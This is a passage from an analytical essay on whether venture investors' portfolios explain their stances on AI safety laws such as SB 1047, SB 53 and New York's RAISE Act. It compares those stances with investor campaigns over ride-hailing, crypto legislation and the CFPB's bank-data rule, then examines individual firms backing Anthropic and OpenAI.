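One possible explanation is that a developer judges the current bill, whose costs it can estimate, while an investor with many companies cares more about the bills that might follow. That would fit Andreessen Horowitz's emphasis on precedent. Or the firm may believe that governments should not regulate software development, in which case its portfolio has little to do with its position. The evidence is too thin to tell which explanation is right, because only Andreessen Horowitz left a detailed record on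 both bills.

New York's RAISE Act is a partly comparable case. In May 2025, thirty-one investors and firms wrote to legislative leaders about the yearly outside audits and liability provisions in the bill as then drafted, Empire Report records. They argued that there were hardly any qualified auditors, so the audits would delay products and give a new and unproven industry power over what developers could release. They also thought liability would stop individuals and small teams from publishing open models. According to Perault, the bill's thresholds at that time were based on training costs, with a minimum of $5 million per model and $100 million in total.

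The complaint about audits comes closer than anything else in these letters to the cost-of-delay mechanism, because the investors objected to lost time as well as expense. New York's final law uses SB 53's thresholds and requires no yearly outside audit, so it resolved the letter's most specific objection. A dataset can therefore list the signatories as opponents of the May 2025 draft, but listing them as opponents of the enacted law would be a guess.

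### What opponents would accept instead

Investors who oppose state safety laws differ in what they want from the federal government. NVCA endorsed a ten-year moratorium that would have blocked such laws without replacing them with federal rules. Andreessen Horowitz now asks for a federal law that includes some duties.

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that Congress govern how companies develop models and that states punish harmful uses, such as fraud or discrimination. A federal office would test models for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical or biological attacks. Developers of powerful base models would have to disclose who built the model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the languages and kinds of input it supports, and the terms of its licence.

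Much of that list matches what SB 53 already requires every frontier developer to publish with a new model. Andreessen Horowitz's proposal leaves out the law's incident reports and risk frameworks. The firm therefore accepts a legal duty to describe a model, but its plan would not require the developer to make the model safer.

The venture firm a16z is also wary of strict federal rules. In its *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune imagines the ten biggest labs designing safety benchmarks for a regulator to approve, which would let the labs write rules that no new company could meet. Perault dismisses impact assessments and audits as paperwork that burdens startups without preventing much harm. Both welcomed the White House framework of March 2026, partly because it contains few proposals about model development.

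McCune's fear of regulatory capture is reasonable for a licensing system, and it fits the theory that a rule can help one developer at a rival's expense. An investor that owns shares in challengers should fear such a rule most. But McCune's firm made a similar objection to SB 1047 while OpenAI, Google and Meta, which the bill would supposedly have helped, were lobbying against it.

### Investors who favour safety duties

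Omidyar Network (2025), a philanthropic and investment organisation built on the fortune of eBay's founder, supported SB 53 before Newsom signed it. Its chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, said the bill would provide "the regulatory clarity that companies and investors have been seeking". In June 2026, Omidyar Network (2026) also backed SB 813, a bill to create a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, along with a companion measure.

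Kubzansky and NVCA both argued from the premise that investors dislike uncertainty, but they reached opposite conclusions. NVCA thinks a state law creates uncertainty because other states may pass different ones, while Kubzansky thinks it removes uncertainty because developers know what the state expects of them. Both could be right about different investors, since a frontier developer's owners may value a settled rule, while owners of small startups gain little from clarity about a law that doesn't apply to them.

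Omidyar Network is the kind of supporter one would expect from the timeline and profit-share arguments, because it has a social mission and is funded by its founder's wealth instead of by limited partners who want cash by a certain date. But the mission alone would explain its position. Support from an ordinary ten-year venture fund would be much more informative, but it is harder to find.

Ordinary venture firms have been more willing to make voluntary promises. In November 2023, more than thirty of them, including General Catalyst, signed responsible-AI commitments published by the nonprofit Responsible Innovation Labs. They promised to encourage the startups they fund to forecast risks, test their products and be open about how they work. The commitments had no penalties, and signatories remained free to oppose any bill in Sacramento. But they show that some general partners were willing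 to be publicly associated with AI safety while others in the industry mocked the idea. Notion said SB 1047 should pass partly because promises of this kind were not enough.

Opponents also claim to take a long view. NVCA told Newsom that venture funds last ten to fifteen years, longer than any other asset class holds its investments. Andreessen Horowitz says its own funds last ten to twenty years, so it cares whether products and markets will still be healthy years from now. This argument is the reverse of the short-timelines hypothesis, and it is partly true. A fund that has just bought shares in a startup should care about harm over the next decade. But a fund's lifespan is a poor guide to how long it will keep any one company. For example, a twelve-year-old fund that plans to sell its shares next spring has a short horizon.

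### Counting signatures

Letters like these can't be treated as surveys. The 140 founders who signed Y Combinator's letter equal about 3% of the 4,200 California AI startups that had raised venture capital since 2020, by NVCA's count. The letter doesn't show what the other 97% thought. Y Combinator gathered the signatures in under 48 hours, which left founders little time to compare the letter with the bill. A separate *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto let anyone sign through a public form, so its signature count partly reflects how widely people shared the link.

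Counting people instead of firms can also mislead in a study of portfolios, because partners who share the same funds are one observation. Ten of the thirty-one signatories to the New York letter came from Union Square Ventures, and three came from MetaProp, which invests in property technology. The list is only about half as long when counted by firm.

Founders may have signed because an investor asked. A startup depends on Y Combinator for introductions to later investors, so its founder might sign a letter without caring about the bill. Investors may equally have adopted their founders' views. Notion's letter shows that a venture-backed company could publicly support SB 1047 while leading VC firms were attacking it. But Notion was already large and well known, and a three-person startup might feel less free to do the same.

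A company's position on a bill does not reveal its investors' positions. Menlo Ventures and Lightspeed own large stakes in Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53. They may have agreed with that decision, argued against it in private or left it to the company. Andreessen Horowitz, by contrast, publishes so much that a reader who counted documents would conclude that the venture industry strongly opposes safety rules, even though most of the documents come from that one firm's policy staff.

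## Comparison with crypto, fintech and ride-hailing

The main AI safety bills all place duties on companies that venture investors own or might later own. Opposition to those bills therefore can't show whether investors dislike regulation in general or only rules that burden their own investments. Disputes in ride-hailing, crypto and fintech (financial technology) are better evidence, because some of the rules in question would have helped the investors' companies.

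### Ride-hailing and regulatory entrepreneurship

Regulatory entrepreneurs are companies that sell a legally doubtful product and try to get the law changed. Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, reserve the term for companies whose plans depend heavily on that change. A carmaker that lobbies against emissions limits doesn't qualify, because its business is already legal and it only wants to keep costs down.

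Such a company starts in a legal grey area. Most large American cities regulated taxis heavily, often requiring special licences and issuing few of them. Uber, whose app matches passengers with drivers, ran what amounted to a taxi dispatch service without waiting for those cities to change their rules. A company like this then grows as fast as it can, until so many people rely on it that it is "too big to ban". If officials still try to restrict it, it asks its users for help.

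Uber rallied its passengers against regulation in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a cap on its growth. It added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed passengers a 25-minute wait for a car and then directed them to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber also offered free rides to a protest at City Hall. The city dropped the plan in July. Barry and Pollman warned that the victory might not last, and New York capped ride-hailing licences in 2018.

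Companies have traditionally relied on quiet access to officials. Uber instead tried to make its disputes with them as public as possible, a strategy that works only if customers would notice losing the service.

Venture investors stood to gain or lose a lot from these campaigns. The VC firm Benchmark invested in Uber in 2011, and Uber did not list until 2019. For most of that time, the value of Benchmark's stake depended on whether cities would tolerate the service. Barry and Pollman report that Uber was worth more than $60 billion by early 2016. They write that companies of this kind end up either bankrupt or worth billions, often depending on how legal questions are resolved.

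But the companies did most of the campaigning, and some regulatory entrepreneurs were not backed by a venture fund. ResponsibleOhio spent over $20 million on a failed ballot measure that would have legalised marijuana and given the measure's backers the exclusive right to grow it for recreational use in the state. Tesla was already a listed company for much of its fight against state laws that banned selling cars directly to customers.

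Uber also kept fighting regulation after its early investors became free to sell their shares. About a year later, in 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent more than $200 million on Proposition 22, a successful California ballot measure that let them keep treating drivers as contractors. Companies can therefore campaign this way without an approaching fund deadline, though a deadline may add to the pressure.

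### How tokens give investors an earlier exit

Crypto investors can sometimes sell much sooner than other venture investors. A fund that backs a startup building a blockchain network may receive tokens as well as shares. Tokens are digital units recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. They can start trading as soon as the network launches, even if the startup has no revenue and nobody would buy the company. To sell its shares, the fund would usually have to wait for an acquisition or a stock-market listing, often for a decade or more.

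Investors' contracts usually delay token sales. Suppose a network launches two years after a fund invests, and the contract lets the fund sell a third of its tokens at the end of each of years four, five and six. If each third sells for $30 million, then at a 20% discount rate the $90 million total is worth about $37 million at the time of the investment. The same $90 million from a listing in year ten would be worth $14.5 million. This assumes the fund can sell at a steady price, which may be optimistic, because many tokens have few buyers and a large sale can push the price down.

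Early sales also give a fund less reason to care about harm that comes later. Andreessen Horowitz denies investing this way, writing in a letter to a federal regulator that its funds typically have a ten-year horizon and that it does not speculate on short-term price movements (a16z, 2024). A fund can hold a token for ten years, but it can also sell early, an option the owner of private shares does not have.

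That choice depends on the law. If a token is a security, as a share is, American law restricts how its issuer can sell it and where it can trade. If it is a commodity, like gold, the restrictions are lighter. The same letter included a complaint that it was still unclear which tokens belonged in which category. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Coinbase, a crypto exchange, for operating without registration. Andreessen Horowitz had backed Coinbase ten years earlier. The commission dropped the case in 2025. A law that classified tokens could therefore affect both the value of a crypto fund's companies and how soon the fund can sell its tokens.

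### The GENIUS Act and the CLARITY Act

Crypto investors have asked Congress for two main laws, and Congress has passed one of them, the GENIUS Act, which was signed in July 2025. It regulates stablecoins, tokens that issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every dollar of stablecoins with a dollar of safe assets and publish monthly reports on those reserves.

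Andreessen Horowitz welcomed the law. *How Big Bank Fees Could Kill Fintech Competition* (da Costa, Rampell and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter from the firm's fintech team, called it landmark legislation that provided "clear rules for stablecoins". The firm objected to SB 53, which mostly requires published documents and incident reports, but supported this law, which dictates what a company must do with its customers' money. The likely reason is that the law, along with imposing duties, made clear that stablecoins were legal to use, so a bank or shop that had avoided them because of their unclear legal status could now consider using them.

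The newsletter also discussed the other bill on the industry's list, the CLARITY Act, a "market structure" bill that would set rules for digital assets more broadly. The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called it the "next logical step" after the GENIUS Act. On 15 September 2026, the bill got 49 of the 60 Senate votes it needed to advance, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it.

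The CLARITY Act has almost run out of time. *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?* (Daodu, 2026), written after the November elections, explains that pending bills lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 and that Democrats will control that Congress. Two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, have raised the possibility of a new version in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Horsford, Gottheimer Point to Possible New CLARITY Act Version in 2027*, 2026). A Democratic bill could contain stricter duties than crypto investors wanted, and the investors' reaction would show how much regulation they will accept in exchange for legal certainty.

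### Fairshake's election record

The crypto industry exerts political influence mainly through Fairshake, a network of super PACs whose backers include Coinbase and Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future, the AI super PAC, shares donors and staff with Fairshake. After the 2024 elections, Fairshake claimed a 91% win rate and took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who had chaired the Senate Banking Committee.

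In November 2026 Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated those races by how close they were. Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. (That makes 84 of 92, so White and Fairshake must have counted a few races differently.) Picking sides by coin toss in 18 races would get at least 10 right about 41% of the time.

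White is a longstanding critic of the crypto industry, and deciding which races are competitive takes some judgement. But the spending totals support the same conclusion. About half of the $154.5 million that Fairshake spent went to races its side lost. The worst result was in Ohio, where Brown ran for the Senate again and won despite the $64 million the industry spent to stop him. That was the most it had ever spent on one race and, as White (2026) calculated in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, nearly five times what it spent on any other race in the cycle.

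Fairshake won only one of its four competitive general-election races. In Nebraska, it spent $13.5 million to protect a Republican senator on the Banking Committee from Dan Osborn, an independent who had spoken positively about crypto. So Fairshake considered more than an opponent's views on crypto, and would spend heavily to keep an ally in a useful seat.

Crypto money did better in primaries. Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of that (64%) backed winners. Money may have more effect in a primary, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known, or the super PACs may have picked stronger candidates. The win rate can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it doesn't show who would have won without the money.

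The CLARITY Act vote is a useful test of whether fear of Fairshake sways legislators. Senators voted seven weeks before the November elections, when they remembered Brown's defeat and did not yet know that he would return. Every Democrat still voted against the bill, which was the industry's most important. Fear of Fairshake may have changed other votes.

### Venture investors and the bank-data rule

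People usually move money from a bank to an investment app such as Robinhood through an aggregator, a company that fetches account details from banks. Plaid is the largest. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, gives consumers a right to electronic information about their financial products. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule to implement that right. Among other things, the rule barred banks from charging aggregators and apps for the data.

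A banking group and its co-plaintiffs sued on the day the CFPB's open banking rule came out, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*. The Consumer Bankers Association later told the bureau that it supported customers' access to their own information, but that the rule went far beyond what the law required.

In July 2025, reports emerged that JPMorgan Chase had sent price lists to aggregators. *Crypto Industry Asks President Trump to Stop JPMorgan's 'Punitive Tax'* put the possible cost to Plaid at up to $300 million a year, more than 75% of its revenue. That figure is second-hand and reflects an opening price, not what Plaid paid. But even half that fee would have taken more than a third of Plaid's revenue, a far larger loss than any AI law now in force could impose on a large developer. JPMorgan argued that it was recovering the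 cost of data sharing and security. Payments Dive reported that the chief executive of another bank, PNC, agreed and said his bank was considering fees too.

Venture investors sided with the rule. Alex Rampell, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in the firm's newsletter that JPMorgan aimed to strangle competition, that enforcing Section 1033 was the CFPB's job, and that no new law was needed. In August, finance and technology executives asked President Trump to oppose the fees. The Financial Technology Association's *Open Banking CEO Letter to President Trump* (2025) lists Meyer Malka of the VC firm Ribbit Capital as a signatory, along with the heads of Plaid, PayPal and Robinhood. The American Fintech Council's copy of the letter, *Federal Joint Coalition Letter*, also lists Matt Huang, co-founder of the crypto investment firm Paradigm. The crypto exchange Kraken said it had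 signed a letter against the fees because the stakes went beyond fintech, according to The Paypers' *Crypto companies push for blocking bank fees on open banking*.

Schwartz (2025) pointed out in *Inside the battle between the old guard and the upstarts* that many of these people had previously wanted to abolish the CFPB, and asked whether a regulation that creates more freedom in a market is really deregulation.

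The ban on fees is hard to describe as deregulation, because it sets a price of zero for something that banks want to sell. An investor who opposed regulation on principle would let them charge for it. Rampell answers that bank customers can't easily leave, so banks have "hostages, not customers", and that a new competitor would need years to get a banking licence. This is a serious argument, and governments have long used similar ones to justify controlling prices on railways and power lines. It also suited the firm's portfolio, since Andreessen Horowitz and Ribbit had both invested in Plaid, which would have paid the fees.

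Some supporters of the rule were open about their financial interest. FDATA, a trade group for companies that use bank data, urged the CFPB not to legalise fees and warned against endangering its members' "significant strategic investments".

Fund deadlines explain little here, because PayPal and Robinhood were already listed when their chief executives signed the letter, so their early investors no longer needed an exit. Listed and private companies took the same side because fees would have hurt both.

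Neither side has the rule it wants. The CFPB reopened the matter in August 2025, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement of the existing rule that October, according to Cooley's *Personal Financial Data Rights Interim Final Rule Expected Soon*. The bureau said it would issue a temporary replacement, but in August 2026 it instead sent the White House a new proposal for review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) describes this review as one of the last steps before publication. The proposal may let banks charge for data access after a certain number of free requests, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026).

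Bloom Credit (2026) noted that the proposal was still under review in October. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either the banks or the fintech companies to sue, depending on the proposal's fee rules. Meanwhile, JPMorgan has reached private deals with Plaid and similar companies.

### A payments rule the same firm tried to narrow

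Eighteen months before Rampell's article, Andreessen Horowitz had asked the same bureau to regulate less. In November 2023 the CFPB proposed to supervise large payment apps, which would let its examiners inspect a company's records without first suspecting it of breaking the law. The proposal covered companies that handled at least five million consumer payments a year, except small businesses.

In its January 2024 letter, the firm objected to the proposal's effect on crypto. The CFPB wanted to treat many digital assets as "funds" and cited five court decisions in support. The firm replied that four of those decisions concerned only bitcoin and the fifth concerned e-gold, an older digital currency. It also argued that most people buy NFTs, which are unique digital items, to enjoy them as art rather than to pay for things.

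Its other main concern was "self-hosted" wallets, which let people store the keys to their own tokens. The company that makes such a wallet never holds the customer's money and can't see most of what the customer does with it. The firm compared these wallets to physical ones and thought the CFPB should supervise neither.

The letter opposed only part of the proposed rule. It did not ask the CFPB to withdraw the proposal, and its changes would have left apps that move ordinary dollars under supervision. The part it opposed mattered to the firm, which then had $7.6 billion of its $35 billion in crypto funds. The CFPB's final rule, issued in November 2024, covered only payments in dollars and raised the threshold to 50 million a year. Congress repealed it in 2025.

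The same firm took opposite attitudes to the same regulator in these two disputes. The bank-data rule mainly burdened banks and helped fintech startups, while the payments rule would have burdened crypto companies. The firm's preference for rules that benefit its portfolio explains both positions.

The firm's positions also fit a principle it states in the letter, that people should control their own digital information. Customers gain control if banks must share customers' data, and arguably keep more control if nobody supervises their wallets. A good way to separate the two explanations would be to see how the firm responds to a rule that gives customers more control at the expense of its own companies, such as a requirement that Coinbase hand customer data to rival exchanges for free.

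### What the cases have in common

The table compares the disputes with the one over AI safety rules, as of early December 2026.

| | Ride-hailing | Crypto | Bank data | AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the winners | Benchmark and other VC firms (Uber) | Andreessen Horowitz (Coinbase); crypto funds (tokens) | Andreessen Horowitz and Ribbit (Plaid) | Menlo and Lightspeed (Anthropic); Sequoia (Anthropic and OpenAI); large corporations |
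| How soon they could sell | Eight years from Benchmark's investment to the listing | Tokens often within a few years; about seven years for Coinbase shares | Plaid was still private in August 2025; Robinhood and PayPal had listed | Anthropic listed in November 2026, but many holders probably can't sell until May 2027 |
| Effect on the largest holding | Old taxi rules could close the business; new ones could make it lawful | The CLARITY Act would clarify how tokens can trade | A ban on fees would keep access to data cheap | SB 1047 could have blocked a product; SB 53 and the RAISE Act cost little |
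| Main opponents | Taxi owners and city officials | Senate Democrats | Banks | Safety groups, some legislators and some developers |
| Main tactics | Fast growth; petitions from users | Election spending | Public letters; appeals to the president | State lobbying; public letters; election spending |
| Result | Uber operates widely, with limits in some cities | GENIUS Act passed; CLARITY Act stalled | Court blocked the rule; replacement under review | SB 1047 vetoed; SB 53 and the RAISE Act enacted |

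These investors sought a stablecoin law with strict reserve requirements, a new legal framework for other tokens and a ban on bank fees. They wanted each rule because it would make one of their holdings lawful or open a market to it, so "hostile to regulation" describes them poorly.

Simple arithmetic shows why an investor might welcome a costly rule. Suppose a crypto company is worth $1 billion if its product is lawful and nothing if a court bans it, and that it has a 60% chance of surviving under the current law. It is worth $600 million on average. A new law makes the product certainly lawful but imposes duties that take 10% off the company's value. The company is now worth $900 million, so its owners gain $300 million. If p is the chance of survival without the law and c is the share of value that compliance costs, the owners gain whenever

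1 − c > p.

Investors should support the law in this case unless the company already has at least a 90% chance of survival. For an AI developer worth $1 billion, the same 10% burden would cost the owners $100 million with no offsetting benefit, because the business is already lawful. Two investors with the same attitude to regulation can therefore take opposite sides on equally demanding laws.

These cases provide less evidence about the three hypotheses. If approaching deadlines were the main cause of political activity, investors who can sell tokens early should be less active than others, yet crypto investors have been among the biggest political spenders in the country. That counts somewhat against the short-timelines hypothesis. But the law also determines whether they can sell their tokens at all, so they may be spending partly to protect that ability.

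Andreessen Horowitz was prominent in the crypto, bank-data and AI disputes, so the pattern may partly reflect one unusually political firm. The comparison also covers only famous disputes, in which investors felt strongly enough to fight. A full list of rules affecting venture-backed companies would include many that investors complained about and then accepted.

### Where AI differs

Training and selling an AI model is already legal in the United States. Copyright is the closest thing to a grey area, since courts are still deciding when developers can train models on other people's work, but safety rules don't address that. Safety rules therefore can't offer investors what the GENIUS Act did, which was to make a questionable business lawful. They can increase demand by making customers trust AI products more, but that benefit is less certain.

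As a result, AI investors can often get what they want if legislators do nothing. Opponents of SB 1047 won when the bill died, whereas crypto investors needed the CLARITY Act to pass and lost when it failed. The exception is preemption, since investors who want Congress to override state AI laws need a bill to pass. An ordinary bill needs 60 Senate votes, which the CLARITY Act couldn't get, and Fairshake's experience suggests that large election budgets won't easily win those votes.

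AI also differs in the harm it could do to outsiders. The harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, could fall on people who had never used the developer's model. Ride-hailing cost taxi owners money, and crypto has cost many buyers their savings, but passengers and token buyers chose to use the product and could see at least some of the risk.

Governments can usually correct mistakes in regulating ride-hailing. New York dropped its first plan to cap Uber's growth, then imposed a cap three years later. Waiting to see what happens is a much worse policy if the first clear evidence of harm might be a catastrophe. Opponents of AI safety rules can reply that smaller accidents will probably come first and give legislators time to respond. That reply is stronger if the law requires developers to report such accidents, as SB 53 does.

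AI users are also harder to mobilise against safety rules. Uber could show passengers a 25-minute wait, but an AI company can point to little that its customers would lose if it had to publish a safety framework. SB 1047 was more threatening because startups thought they might lose access to open models, and Y Combinator quickly found founders to sign its letter. Even then, the campaign relied on people who build products with AI rather than on the much larger number who use them.

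Investors also face different opponents over AI safety rules. Taxi owners and banks had obvious commercial reasons to resist Uber and Plaid, so investors could present themselves as defending customers against established companies. Many supporters of AI safety rules have no competing product to protect. Andreessen Horowitz's "Little Tech" argument depends on having an established industry to oppose, and the best candidates are large AI developers, many of which have also fought safety bills.

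Those developers are also divided. Crypto's largest donors mostly paid into one network with one set of goals, but AI money went to both sides in 2026, so a candidate who favours AI safety rules can expect help as well as attacks. White describes the AI industry as split over how it wants to be regulated, and cites the example of Manny Rutinel, a Colorado Democrat who unseated a Republican congressman. You Can Push Back, a super PAC concerned mainly with AI regulation, spent $977,000 supporting Rutinel in his primary, and White counts his victory as one for the "AI safety" side.

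Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the crypto company Ripple, funded that super PAC. His funding shows that crypto fortunes don't always pay for campaigns against AI regulation.

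## Paired comparisons of investors and rival explanations

If portfolio structure explains investors' politics, firms with similar portfolios should take similar positions. Comparing eight well-known firms provides a rough check. They are not a random sample, because reporters write mostly about firms with famous holdings or outspoken views.

In the table, "unknown" means no reliable figure is public. "None known" means the firm does not appear to have taken a public position on SB 1047, SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The lists of stakes may be incomplete.

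| Investor | Fund type | AI share | Known stakes in frontier developers | Age of the relevant funds | Position on the bills | Political activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture, growth and crypto funds | About 40% of new capital in 2026 | OpenAI, xAI | Unknown | Opposed SB 1047 and SB 53 | Federal and state lobbying; founders gave $50m to an AI super PAC |
| Khosla Ventures | Venture funds | Unknown | OpenAI | Unknown | Founder attacked SB 1047 | Founder's speeches and posts; lobbying unknown |
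| Sequoia | Permanent fund that supplies closed-end venture funds | Unknown | OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic | Unknown; first backed OpenAI in 2021 and Anthropic in 2026 | None known | Small federal lobbying budget |
| Founders Fund | Venture and growth funds | Unknown | OpenAI, Anthropic | Unknown; co-led an Anthropic round in February 2026 | None known | Little or no federal lobbying; close ties to the administration |
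| General Catalyst | Venture and growth funds | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown; joined two rounds in 2026 | None known; signed voluntary commitments in 2023 | Moderate federal lobbying budget |
| Menlo Ventures | Venture funds | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Lightspeed | Venture and growth funds | Unknown | xAI, Anthropic | Unknown; led an Anthropic round in March 2025 | None known | Tried to calm Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon |
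| Iconiq | Growth funds | Unknown | Anthropic | Unknown; has invested since 2025 | None known | Same as Lightspeed |

TechBriefly (2026) lists Founders Fund and General Catalyst as investors in Anthropic's $30 billion round of February 2026, and GIC (2026) lists General Catalyst again in the next round.

The table's unknown cells make it a very weak test of the short-timelines hypothesis. The only public figure for AI's share of investment covers new money rather than the value of existing holdings. The funds' ages are also missing, though a fund that first bought Anthropic shares in 2025 or 2026 is probably young.

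### Anthropic's backers

Anthropic's venture investors are the hardest test for the idea that AI holdings make investors oppose safety rules. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying it preferred federal rules but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. According to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026), a second gift announced in July 2026 brought the company's donations to Public First Action, the nonprofit tied to Public First, to $40 million.

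Some of these investors have very large gains on Anthropic. Just before the listing, 金融界's *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (2026) put Menlo's stake at about 21 times its cost, which implies a cost of a little over $1 billion for a stake of about $25 billion. If the whole stake sits in funds that pay general partners the usual 20% of profits, Menlo's could collect nearly $5 billion.

Yet Menlo, Lightspeed and Iconiq seem to have said nothing publicly for or against the bills. The California State Assembly committee's summary of who supported and opposed SB 53 lists Anthropic but no venture firm.

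They had little financial reason to speak up. When Newsom signed SB 53, investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion, so a 1.6% stake was worth about $3 billion. If SB 53 added 0.1% to Anthropic's value, and one investor's supportive letter raised the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point, the letter would be worth $30,000 to the fund and $6,000 to its general partners. The partners might well give that up to avoid an argument with a co-investor.

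Investors in Anthropic could also leave lobbying to the company, which spent more than $3.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Shareholders bear part of a company's political spending, so an investor with 1.6% of Anthropic in effect paid about $640,000 of the company's $40 million for Public First Action. That is more than five times what Sequoia reported spending on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025.

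The gift is not evidence that the investor agreed with it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that the seven founders control 50.1% of the shareholder vote and that no VC firm owns more than 5% of the company. Anthropic also has more than 400 venture investors, so any one of them can easily avoid being singled out.

### The Pentagon dispute

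These investors did become active when Anthropic's safety policies threatened its sales. In early 2026, the company refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Defense Department responded by moving to label the company a "supply-chain risk", which could have forced military contractors to stop using its products.

Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Other investors called their contacts in the administration. They told Anthropic they supported it but wanted a settlement, and some complained that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had antagonised officials. Some also thought Amodei could not give in without losing employees and customers who admired the refusal.

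This dispute was over a company's terms of sale, so it is only indirect evidence of how investors view legal duties. It shows that large shareholders can be active in private while leaving no public record. It also fits a simple financial motive, since the investors tried to protect Anthropic's revenue without demanding that it abandon its policy.

Smaller shareholders were more openly divided. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds regretted the public quarrel and said that America's adversaries accepted far fewer constraints, but he expected the Pentagon's move to do the company no real harm. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help Anthropic, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not.

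Neither man's view followed from his expected profit. Russell criticised a stance that he thought would cost him little, and Hable would have accepted a loss. These two interviews show that investors who own the same shares can hold different opinions, but six interviews are too few to show how common views like theirs are.

Menlo and Iconiq are useful to compare because their Anthropic stakes were worth about the same. Iconiq had invested more than $6 billion for shares worth over $26 billion, a roughly fourfold gain, compared with a twenty-one-fold gain for Menlo. If skewed returns drove political activity, Menlo should have been more active than Iconiq. Reuters named Iconiq but not Menlo, although its reporters may have missed Menlo's activity.

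The skewed-returns hypothesis fails for Anthropic's backers if it means that a huge winner is enough to make a firm oppose rules publicly. Short timelines don't explain their behavior either. Menlo's Matt Murphy told CNBC that the firm's job is getting "dollars back into foundations and endowments", as Dina reports, yet Menlo has no known record of opposing the bills. The concentrated-holdings hypothesis fits these investors only if it accounts for how a rule affects the particular company. Even then, it predicts that they won't oppose rules their company supports, but gives little indication of whether they will help pass them.

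### OpenAI's backers and firms that own both

Andreessen Horowitz and Khosla Ventures both own shares in OpenAI, which also opposed SB 1047. Neither firm has a known stake in Anthropic. The other six firms in the table all own Anthropic shares, and none is known to have opposed the bills.

That pattern is weaker evidence than it first appears. If the two opponents were a random pair from the eight firms, the chance that both would be the ones without Anthropic shares is 1 in 28, or 3.6%. But Lightspeed, Iconiq and Sequoia appear to have first invested in Anthropic after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so their shares can't explain why they stayed out of that fight. VC firms normally stay silent, so the two opponents are the exceptions that need explaining.

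Sequoia is the closest match to Andreessen Horowitz. Both hold stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and both depend on a few very large successes. Yet Sequoia has no known position on the bills, so skewed returns and stakes in frontier developers can't be enough to produce public opposition. Sequoia's permanent fund might make it more patient, which would fit the short-timelines hypothesis, but Founders Fund has no permanent fund and no known position either.

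Sequoia also changed its portfolio while keeping its fund structure. Roelof Botha, who ran the firm until November 2025, had avoided Anthropic and warned against putting too much venture money into a few expensive startups. His successors, Pat Grady and Alfred Lin, approved the firm's first Anthropic investment soon afterwards, according to The Decoder. Sequoia became more concentrated in frontier AI because its leaders changed. It has had no known position on safety bills before or after the change.

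Owning rival developers used to be taboo among venture investors. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia and Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, were both preparing to join Anthropic's next round. Founders Fund has also backed both companies. A firm that owns both developers has less to gain from a rule that helps one at the other's expense, which may explain why Sequoia and Founders Fund stay quiet. But Menlo is also quiet and has no known stake in OpenAI, so the three firms may share some other reason for their silence.

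OpenAI's early backers don't all share an outlook. Reid Hoffman's foundation was one of the first investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm, alongside Khosla Ventures. In October 2025, Hoffman defended Anthropic in a public argument with David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser (Fortune, 2025). This shows that a past stake in OpenAI did not make Hoffman hostile to its more safety-minded rival, but not that he would support an AI safety bill.

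OpenAI's employees and its president, Greg Brockman, all have wealth that depends on the company, but their political giving differs. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, while Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that employees' giving was closer to Anthropic's side. This split suggests that owning OpenAI shares does not determine someone's politics, although employees who donate may be unusual and, unlike venture investors, receive no carried interest.

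### Political belief

People who dislike regulation may be drawn to technology and venture capital, in which case their opposition to AI rules would predate their holdings. The best evidence is a study of founders, *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018). It surveyed nearly 700 technology entrepreneurs, whose companies had raised more than $19.6 billion, and compared them with over 1,100 political donors and the general public.

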